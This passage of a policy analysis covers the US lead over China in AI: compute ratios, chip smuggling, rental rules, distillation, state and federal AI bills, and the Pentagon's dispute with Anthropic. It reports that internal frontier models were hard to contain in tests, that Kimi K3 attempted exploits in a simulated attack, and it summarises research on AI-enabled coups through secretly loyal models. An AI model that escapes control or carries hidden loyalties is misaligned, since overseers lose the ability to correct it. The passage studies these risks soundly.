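Anthropic supports its case with a comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2026 agrees. The 2027 figure is less certain because it depends on both companies building what they plan.

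Neither figure measures the compute available to each country. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, which would widen the gap, and those that Chinese developers import, smuggle, rent abroad or buy from other Chinese chipmakers, which would narrow it.

Anthropic takes its other main number from a study of access to compute, which forecasts that if the United States strengthened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of compute since 2022 give a current ratio of about seven.

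Anthropic has also used figures that imply a much larger gap. In December 2025 Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Multiplying those numbers gives a ratio of about 400 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for the 4% figure. The testimony relied on statements by US officials in June 2025. The roadmap comparison is the better guide because it is newer and much closer to Epoch AI's count.

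### From a compute ratio to a lag

A simple formula turns a compute ratio into time. Suppose that American developers have R times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that the compute used in frontier training grows by a factor g each year on both sides. China reaches today's American level when growth has multiplied its own compute by R. That happens after t years, where gᵗ = R, so

t = ln R / ln g.

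Epoch AI's model data give a rough value for g. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute therefore grew 24-fold in 2.3 years, or about 3.9-fold per year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, but g = 4 is a reasonable working value. With R = 11, the lag is 2.40 / 1.39, or about 1.7 years.

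By the same formula, any doubling of China's compute shortens the lag by half a year (ln 2 / ln 4), whatever the ratio was before. This gives a rough way to judge the size of each leak.

The observed lag is much shorter than 1.7 years. A lag of eight months would correspond to an American advantage of only about 2.5 to 1. The formula leaves out improvements in method, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. If those improvements reach both countries and multiply the value of compute by a factor of a each year, the lag becomes ln R / ln(g × a). The last column of the table assumes a = 3 for illustration.

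| Compute ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Lag with g = 4 | Lag if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 | 28 months | 16 months |
| 11 | Forecast under tighter US restrictions | 21 months | 12 months |
| 7 | National shares of compute since 2022 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 2.5 | Ratio that would produce the lag CAISI measured | 8 months | 4 months |

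If both countries benefit from the same progress in methods, today's ratio of seven implies a lag of nine months, close to what CAISI found. Much of the puzzle may therefore have an innocent explanation. Researchers publish their ideas, engineers change jobs, and a follower saves money by knowing which approaches worked.

A country's total compute is also a poor measure of how much goes into training its best model. American companies divide their chips among several competing developers and use many of them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with less than a hundredth of the compute behind Grok 4. The formula would put Kimi more than three years behind, but American models had reached its score on Epoch AI's index only about seven months earlier. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with an estimated eighth of the training compute,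 so even within one country, training compute is at best a rough guide to a model's capability.

The rest of the difference comes from leaks, through which Chinese developers obtain American chips or the abilities of American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. Only the homegrown part would remain if every leak closed, and nobody has measured the split well.

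### Smuggled chips

According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. At the H100's launch price, $2.5 billion would buy at most about 73,000 chips. If the charges are true, a single scheme moved enough hardware for a frontier project.

The total may be far larger. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, puts it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips. Huawei should make more chips than that in 2026, but even its best chip is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100. By this rough estimate, restricted American chips may have given China more compute than Huawei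 will produce in 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek. His admission matters because Nvidia, as the seller, is well placed to notice orders that make no commercial sense.

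Smugglers usually need to buy chips in a country where the purchase is legal. In November 2026, the US government responded by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. A licence rule can make a false order riskier, but someone still has to check that the servers are where the buyer said they would be. Anthropic asks for larger enforcement budgets.

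### Rented data centres abroad

Chinese companies can train models on restricted American chips without owning them. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This was legal because US law controlled the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

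The executive branch acted first. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule restricts supplying chips for this purpose, and so restricts the rental of compute indirectly.

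"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, while a frontier project needs tens of thousands. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because the rule combines the totals of data centres that work as one system. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

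The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The early effects look substantial. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. A source told The Business Times that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, may not release its next flagship model until early 2027 or later, partly because of the rule.

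Chinese developers can still rent smaller blocks of chips. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and serve customers from overseas data centres. The rule is also easier to undo than a law, because the administration that issued it could withdraw it. It is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

### Licensed sales to China

The US government opens this channel itself. In December 2025, Chhabra praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips out of China and urged it to keep the H200 out too. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering H200 licences case by case.

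Even modest Nvidia sales to China could matter because Nvidia produces so much more compute than Huawei. If Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia, licences for another 4% of Nvidia's output would give China as much additional compute as Huawei's entire output. Officials can prevent this without new laws or enforcement techniques by refusing licence applications or limiting the volume.

Supporters of chip sales argue that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American technology if they can buy it, and will have less reason to help Huawei improve. Chhabra replies that the Chinese government wants other countries to depend on China and will accept American chips only until it can make its own. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes also dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If they are right, sales would add to China's compute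 now without making China much more dependent on American technology later. The executive would benefit from access to the chips, though, and so has a reason to make the sales sound harmless.

### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities without moving any hardware. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers or use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic says Chinese companies created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs on a large scale. Anthropic is an injured party and sells the product, but Reuters reached a compatible conclusion from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

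Distillation's effect on the lead is hard to measure. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, although American developers have more compute and data. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at the skills the index measures, or the ordinary advantage of following someone else.

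A delay at Z.AI as distillation reportedly got harder is better evidence. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This single anonymous account suggests that the safeguards slowed Z.AI, but it can't establish by how much.

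To make it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, companies can look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and warn one another. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. It wants Congress to clarify that this kind of copying is illegal, which implies that the law is now uncertain. Chip limits also help, because a developer needs compute to use the answers it collects. But a company that sells its model to the public can't hide the outputs from every customer who might copy them, and tighter checks also burden honest users.

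tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention among the leaks because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively fixable. By its nature it also helps a follower more than a leader. A model trained on another's answers can approach the original cheaply, but its developer needs other methods to get ahead.

### Open weights and stolen weights

American open-weight models have given away relatively little frontier capability. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, in the same week, released its closed model GPT-5, which scored about ten points higher on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has usually advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, by Epoch AI's measure, so the gap is about nine months of progress.

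Chinese open-weight releases matter more, because they make near-frontier ability available to anyone. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But the average gap in score is eight points, and models usually take about seven months to gain that much. So even on a single index, the estimated lag depends on how one converts points into time.

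When Chinese developers publish their models' weights, a lead over China is worth less against everyone else, because anyone can use those models. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot scheduled the release of the model's weights for 27 July. Governments can't recall published weights, so they can only repair the software that the model might attack. American companies can compete with it for users on price and quality.

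In May, Anthropic thought Chinese developers were moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private. Kimi K3 is a large exception. If the trend takes hold, fewer governments and criminals will get these models, but outsiders will find it harder to measure how capable China's models are.

Theft of model weights would remove more of the lead at once than any other leak. A thief who copied the best American model would immediately have all its abilities, including any its developer had withheld from the public. The thief would still need enough chips to run it widely, and would have to steal again or catch up in research when the next model came out. Theft would therefore probably do the most damage if AI begins to speed up its own development, because the stolen model could then help build its successor.

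The main defence of model weights is security inside the companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a legal defence by creating an export category for certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category, as Morrison Foerster explains. The removal makes little difference to theft, since a thief wouldn't have applied for an export licence, but this particular control no longer applies to companies that want to send weights abroad.

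### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics argue that export controls force China to build what it can no longer buy. A good example is LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, says it trained entirely on Chinese-made processors. The model matched American models from February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Triolo, one of the critics, told the magazine that this would have been inconceivable when the controls began in October 2022.

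This is real progress, and it weakens any claim that Chinese chips can't train large models, but it doesn't show how many such models China could train at once. Huawei still lacks Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory for most of its chips. If the roadmap comparison is right, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's will halve in 2027, even if Huawei grows quickly.

Anthropic adds that Beijing began its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the American controls. The government would therefore have spent heavily on chips anyway. This doesn't settle how much the controls have sped up the industry's growth, because we can't observe how it would have grown since 2022 without them.

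When the United States blocks sales of finished chips, Chinese developers have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers, money and engineers who fix its software. But US limits on memory and chipmaking tools restrict how many chips Huawei can make. Critics are probably right that blocking chip sales increases demand for Huawei's chips, though production figures suggest that supply is the tighter constraint for now. A government that blocked chips but allowed tool sales would help Huawei with both demand and supply. Supply could become less of a constraint if China learned to produce memory in volume, which seems closer than advanced lithography.

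### How long a lead these facts support

In mid-2026, the United States led by about five to eight months in publicly available models. The lower figure comes from Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index and the higher one from CAISI's tests of DeepSeek. The lead was longer in offensive cyber skills and very short or absent in some kinds of everyday coding. The overall lead may have grown since. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

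Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead is possible but demanding. An elevenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 12 months if China continues to share in the world's progress in methods, and 21 months if it gains nothing from that progress. The longer figure is unrealistic while researchers publish and change employers. The present evidence seems to support a lead of about a year at most. Even that would require the United States to enforce the new rental rule, reduce smuggling, limit licensed sales and make distillation much harder, all at the same time.

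Faster growth in AI would shorten even that lead. If training compute grew tenfold a year instead of fourfold, an elevenfold compute advantage would give a lead of about 12 months instead of 21, before counting any improvement in methods. The first clear test of the tighter controls will come in 2027. Data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences or end their larger Chinese contracts, and Chinese companies will have built the models they release after that without much of the compute they used to rent.

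## Whether democratic governments control their own AI companies

With a lead of about a year, a few American companies would have the strongest AI models. Voters' control over those companies depends on Congress, the states, the courts and the president, which often disagree. The president's officials have used the most forceful powers so far, mainly through purchasing and national security law. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

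### Testing before release

The federal testing body, CAISI, evaluates some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. A company can decline to take part, or release a model that did badly. CAISI also seems to lack a firm basis in law, since OpenAI asks Congress to make it permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computers.

Amodei would make testing mandatory in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Either a government agency or private firms authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. He would let the government block a release only because of those four risks, and he would add protections against political favouritism. Without these limits, an administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked. But the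 four areas don't cover the government's own use of AI, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at watching citizens.

### State laws

The only American statutes written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster noted in July.

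State authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which every developer covered by the law takes in within a day, since the law applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws work mainly through disclosure, because a company that has published its safety rules will find it harder to abandon them quietly. None of the three laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model, and no state can control how the Pentagon uses one.

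OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common parts of these laws into a national standard and then override state laws on the same risks. This would spare companies from complying with several versions of one rule. It would also remove the only binding rules now in place, so protection against these risks would depend heavily on how strong the federal standard is.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has moved away from overriding the states. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards and duties that increase with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national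 rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

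- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves more to the regulator's judgement.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to make its case first, instead of waiting to see whether the government objects.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the present American lead over China.

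All three would give new powers to a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. They would make companies more accountable to the government, but they wouldn't by themselves make the government more accountable to anyone else.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

A rule that applies at release does not cover a model that its developer never releases. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It said these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company could still use an internal model to write its code or help build the next model.

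California's law covers part of this gap. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public has no right to see these summaries.

OpenAI proposes that outside assessors certified by CAISI regularly check powerful internal models, the security around them, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI concedes that policymakers cannot yet reliably measure that progress. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act might learn of a dangerous model sooner because they would already be working inside the companies. They would also need protection from those companies and from political pressure, because advance knowledge of the best models is valuable to both companies and politicians.

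### Purchasing and emergency powers

A federal department can set conditions on the AI it buys without waiting for Congress. These conditions affect only companies that want government business, and they can add safeguards or remove them. OpenAI suggests that agencies refuse frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation. By contrast, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

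A June presidential memo also requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of an operation. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault or an abuse needs its customer's permission before it changes the model.

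The government can use emergency powers even on companies that don't want to sell to it. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic. The executive can act first and leave the courts to review its actions afterwards, as with the June 2026 order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Such orders are fast, but they don't give the public a settled rule for judging the next one.

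### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

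On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

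Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, one of which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The courts reached opposite results:

| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A military procurement statute with a narrow definition of supply-chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader one |
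| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a prompt chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| What followed? | The court set the designation aside and ordered an injunction | The exclusion stands |

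The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic keeps over a model it has sold. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the company had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining reason was distrust of the company, which officials attributed partly to Anthropic's hostility in the press. Lin also pointed to an email from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic. The day after the designation became final, he told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

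The appeals court majority considered future models, since Anthropic trains its limits into each new one and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the opinion, explains that under this reading the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive.

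Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave two practical examples. He wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and he cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the case identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding.

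The first example is weaker than it sounds, at least for the best-documented refusals. In those cases, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security users. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second example shows a real difficulty for a commander, who needs to know before an operation whether a supplier will object.

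Lin's ruling left Anthropic's other designation in place. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael said publicly a week later that the company was still a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic.

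### An elected government against a company

The government's supporters see the dispute as being about who commands the armed forces, since voters elected the president and not Anthropic's managers. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the appeals hearing in May. People who like Anthropic's two limits could share this concern. If another company refused to let its model help defend an ally, many of them would want the government to prevail.

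Anthropic's supporters think the government punished the company for setting limits. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the law required the Pentagon to consider such milder steps first. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was meant for saboteurs and deceivers, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

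Much of this conflict disappears if one separates choosing a supplier from penalising one. Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The first reading gives the Pentagon good reason to reject a contract with limits it can't accept, but not obviously to stop a maker of truck parts from using Claude in its accounts department. The second reading explains the February orders well, which went far beyond purchasing. It is less convincing as an argument for letting a company decide, year after year, how much surveillance Americans live under.

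Congress could settle that question by passing laws that limit AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then carry limits that elected representatives had chosen, and Anthropic would have less reason to insist on its own. The phrase now includes practices that Congress has never considered, such as government agencies buying data that Americans share with private companies and analysing it in bulk. Amodei wants to close this loophole because AI could make such data far more revealing.

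### How a government or small group could escape its checks

A government that fully controls its AI companies may still be dangerous if it no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. This resembles the danger Amodei sees in automated repression, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate might otherwise stop a coup.

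They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy military and administrative AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give the model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helped build. Or a few people, in a company or a government project, could have sole use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. These routes can combine, and a leader need not start with military force. AI could help an elected president weaken courts and opponents gradually, with a legal pretext for each step.

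The argument depends on AI being able to replace people across armies and ministries, which no government has tried on a large scale. Human soldiers also still control most weapons. But the changes that would make a coup easier would probably look ordinary. A ministry might automate a department to save money, with no coup in mind, and a later leader would find that the department no longer employed anyone who could object.

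Their remedies are relevant to the Anthropic dispute. They want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' intended behaviour and their terms for government contracts. The Pentagon's demand that it be allowed all lawful uses makes such terms harder to negotiate. But they also want outside audits for secret loyalties, and they count company insiders among the people who might seize power. This supports part of the Pentagon's complaint, since a supplier that can shape a military model's behaviour also needs oversight. Buying military AI from several suppliers, which they also propose, would reduce the power of any one company, though it helps less if all of them must accept the same terms.

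Amodei's proposals for autonomous weapons are also meant to preserve some ability to refuse. Besides the off switch held by a court or legal panel, he suggests training the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. This would be hard to do well. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim to be the legitimate authority, and a machine that had to choose between them would be making a political decision.

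He has some of the same suspicion of companies, which he says have at times grown powerful enough to capture a state. Anthropic tries to address this risk with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may restrain Anthropic's managers, but voters don't choose its members and can't remove them.

### The condition of American democracy

These safeguards all depend on working courts and a legislature that defends its powers. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, scores these institutions in almost every country. Its *Democracy Report 2026*, which covers 2025, no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for more than 50 years. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy, which means that voters can replace their leaders but other limits on the executive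 have weakened. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell most, by about a third in one year, while the quality of elections held steady.

V-Dem relies for much of its data on the judgement of country experts, who may share political views or overreact to recent events. A one-year fall is also easier to reverse than a long one. Even so, a weaker Congress fits what has happened in AI policy, where the president's officials have acted through memos, orders and contracts while bills have stalled.

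### What democratic control can mean

Democratic control requires more than companies obeying the elected president. The voters' other representatives and the courts also need a role, and the government should have to explain what it plans to do with the technology. The Pentagon's win on appeal is therefore not automatically a gain for democracy. A company's private rules are not democratic control either, since its owners can change them when the market or the management changes.

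A more useful definition of democratic control is that nobody can decide alone, or in secret, what the most powerful AI is used for. Elected legislators would set the limits, and people outside the companies and the president's circle could find out whether anyone was breaking them. A supplier could still openly refuse a contract and lose only that sale.

The United States partly meets this standard. When Judge Lin temporarily blocked the orders against Anthropic, the government complied for more than five months, which is evidence that a court can restrain it. However, the appeals court had earlier refused to pause the other designation because it did not want judges managing military AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Future disputes over military AI will often arise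 in wartime, so courts could use that reason repeatedly.

Congress could do more than the courts to fill the gaps, since judges can only apply existing law. It could give its committees access to assessments of unreleased models and specify which uses of AI against Americans are unlawful. Until it does, the limits on the American government's use of frontier AI will come mostly from laws written before the technology existed and from terms that suppliers insist on even if it means losing the contract.

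## The United States as leader of an allied group

Voters in allied countries can't vote in US elections, but they depend heavily on US decisions about AI. American companies sell these countries the best models and most of the chips. The US government does much of the intelligence and enforcement work behind export controls, and its armed forces protect Japan and South Korea, whose parts of the supply chain are very hard to replace. In return, the United States asks allies to align their policies with its own, mainly by restricting sales to China, screening Chinese investment and keeping American technology from leaking.

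U.S. leadership of an allied group can be a fair bargain in which the United States pays for things the whole group needs, but it can also put pressure on countries that have no other supplier.

### Why allies might need a leader

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s became so severe partly because Britain was no longer able to lead the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his account, a leader keeps its market open and lends in a crisis even when this costs it money, because the system might otherwise break down.

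Export controls raise a similar problem. If they keep China's army weaker, every ally benefits, including one that goes on selling. Suppose each of three allies gains 10 from a ban on selling China a certain tool, and the only one that makes the tool earns 15 from those sales. The ban would bring the group 30 at a cost of 15. But the toolmaker would gain 10 and lose 15, so it would keep selling. A leader can change the toolmaker's decision by offering it something worth more than 5, such as cheaper chips or a defence guarantee, or by threatening to take away something worth that much.

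A large country will sometimes pay for a shared good by itself, as the economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The United States can fund intelligence on smugglers this way, but it can't alone enforce a ban on a tool that only another country makes, because one unwilling supplier can undo the ban.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain where a leader's power to threaten comes from. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian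 banks.

AI has similar hubs, including the American companies that sell access to the best models, as the June 2026 suspension showed. But using this power gives everyone a reason to find another supplier. Allies also have hubs, most importantly ASML's lithography machines, so the United States can't simply give them orders.

Since 2020, American officials and researchers have come up with four main versions of the bargain:

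| Design | Who was in | What they got | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs of democracies, proposed 2020–21 | About a dozen technologically advanced democracies | Joint research and a say in common standards | Coordinated export controls and investment screening |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 18 close allies, with a lower tier for most other countries | Chips without a national cap; a capped supply for the lower tier | Security standards and limits on where companies could build |
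| AI export programme, July 2025 | Any buyer that Washington approves | Chips, models and services as a package, with help to pay for them | Payment, and compliance with US export rules |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | A stated intention to share technology, and a place in joint projects | Nothing binding |

### Clubs of democracies

In *Agile Alliances* (2020), Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed that the United States and its allies defend themselves against authoritarian uses of AI, pool their research, and promote their own standards abroad. They preferred flexible groupings to one grand alliance. Tarun Chhabra, a co-author, later made Anthropic's case for chip controls to the Senate.

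In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, late 2020), Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a more permanent group, the "T-12", made up of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. They chose countries for their commitment to democracy and their general strength in technology. The list left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, although nobody can make a leading AI chip without them.

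In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended a similar coalition. Neither club came into being. The closest equivalent was the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which met from 2021 to 2024 and produced mostly joint statements and studies. Its members were all democracies, but they disagreed about how to regulate American technology companies, and neither side had offered the other much it couldn't already get.

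### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could import AI chips without a national cap.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get almost none.
- All other countries could each import roughly 50,000 chips of the H100's power through 2027, besides small orders and sales to companies with special approval. A government could double its cap by agreeing with Washington on security and export controls.

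The rule also constrained companies from favoured countries. To build data centres around the world under a single approval, a company had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. The 50,000-chip cap was at the low end of what a single frontier project needs, so most countries could have served their own users but would have struggled to train a leading model.

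This bargain was the most precise of the four. A government could look up how many chips it would get, what it would have to do for more, and how it ranked. Many governments resented the ranking. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, fell into the capped group, although they share a single market with France and Germany. Israel, India and Singapore were also capped. Two European commissioners replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

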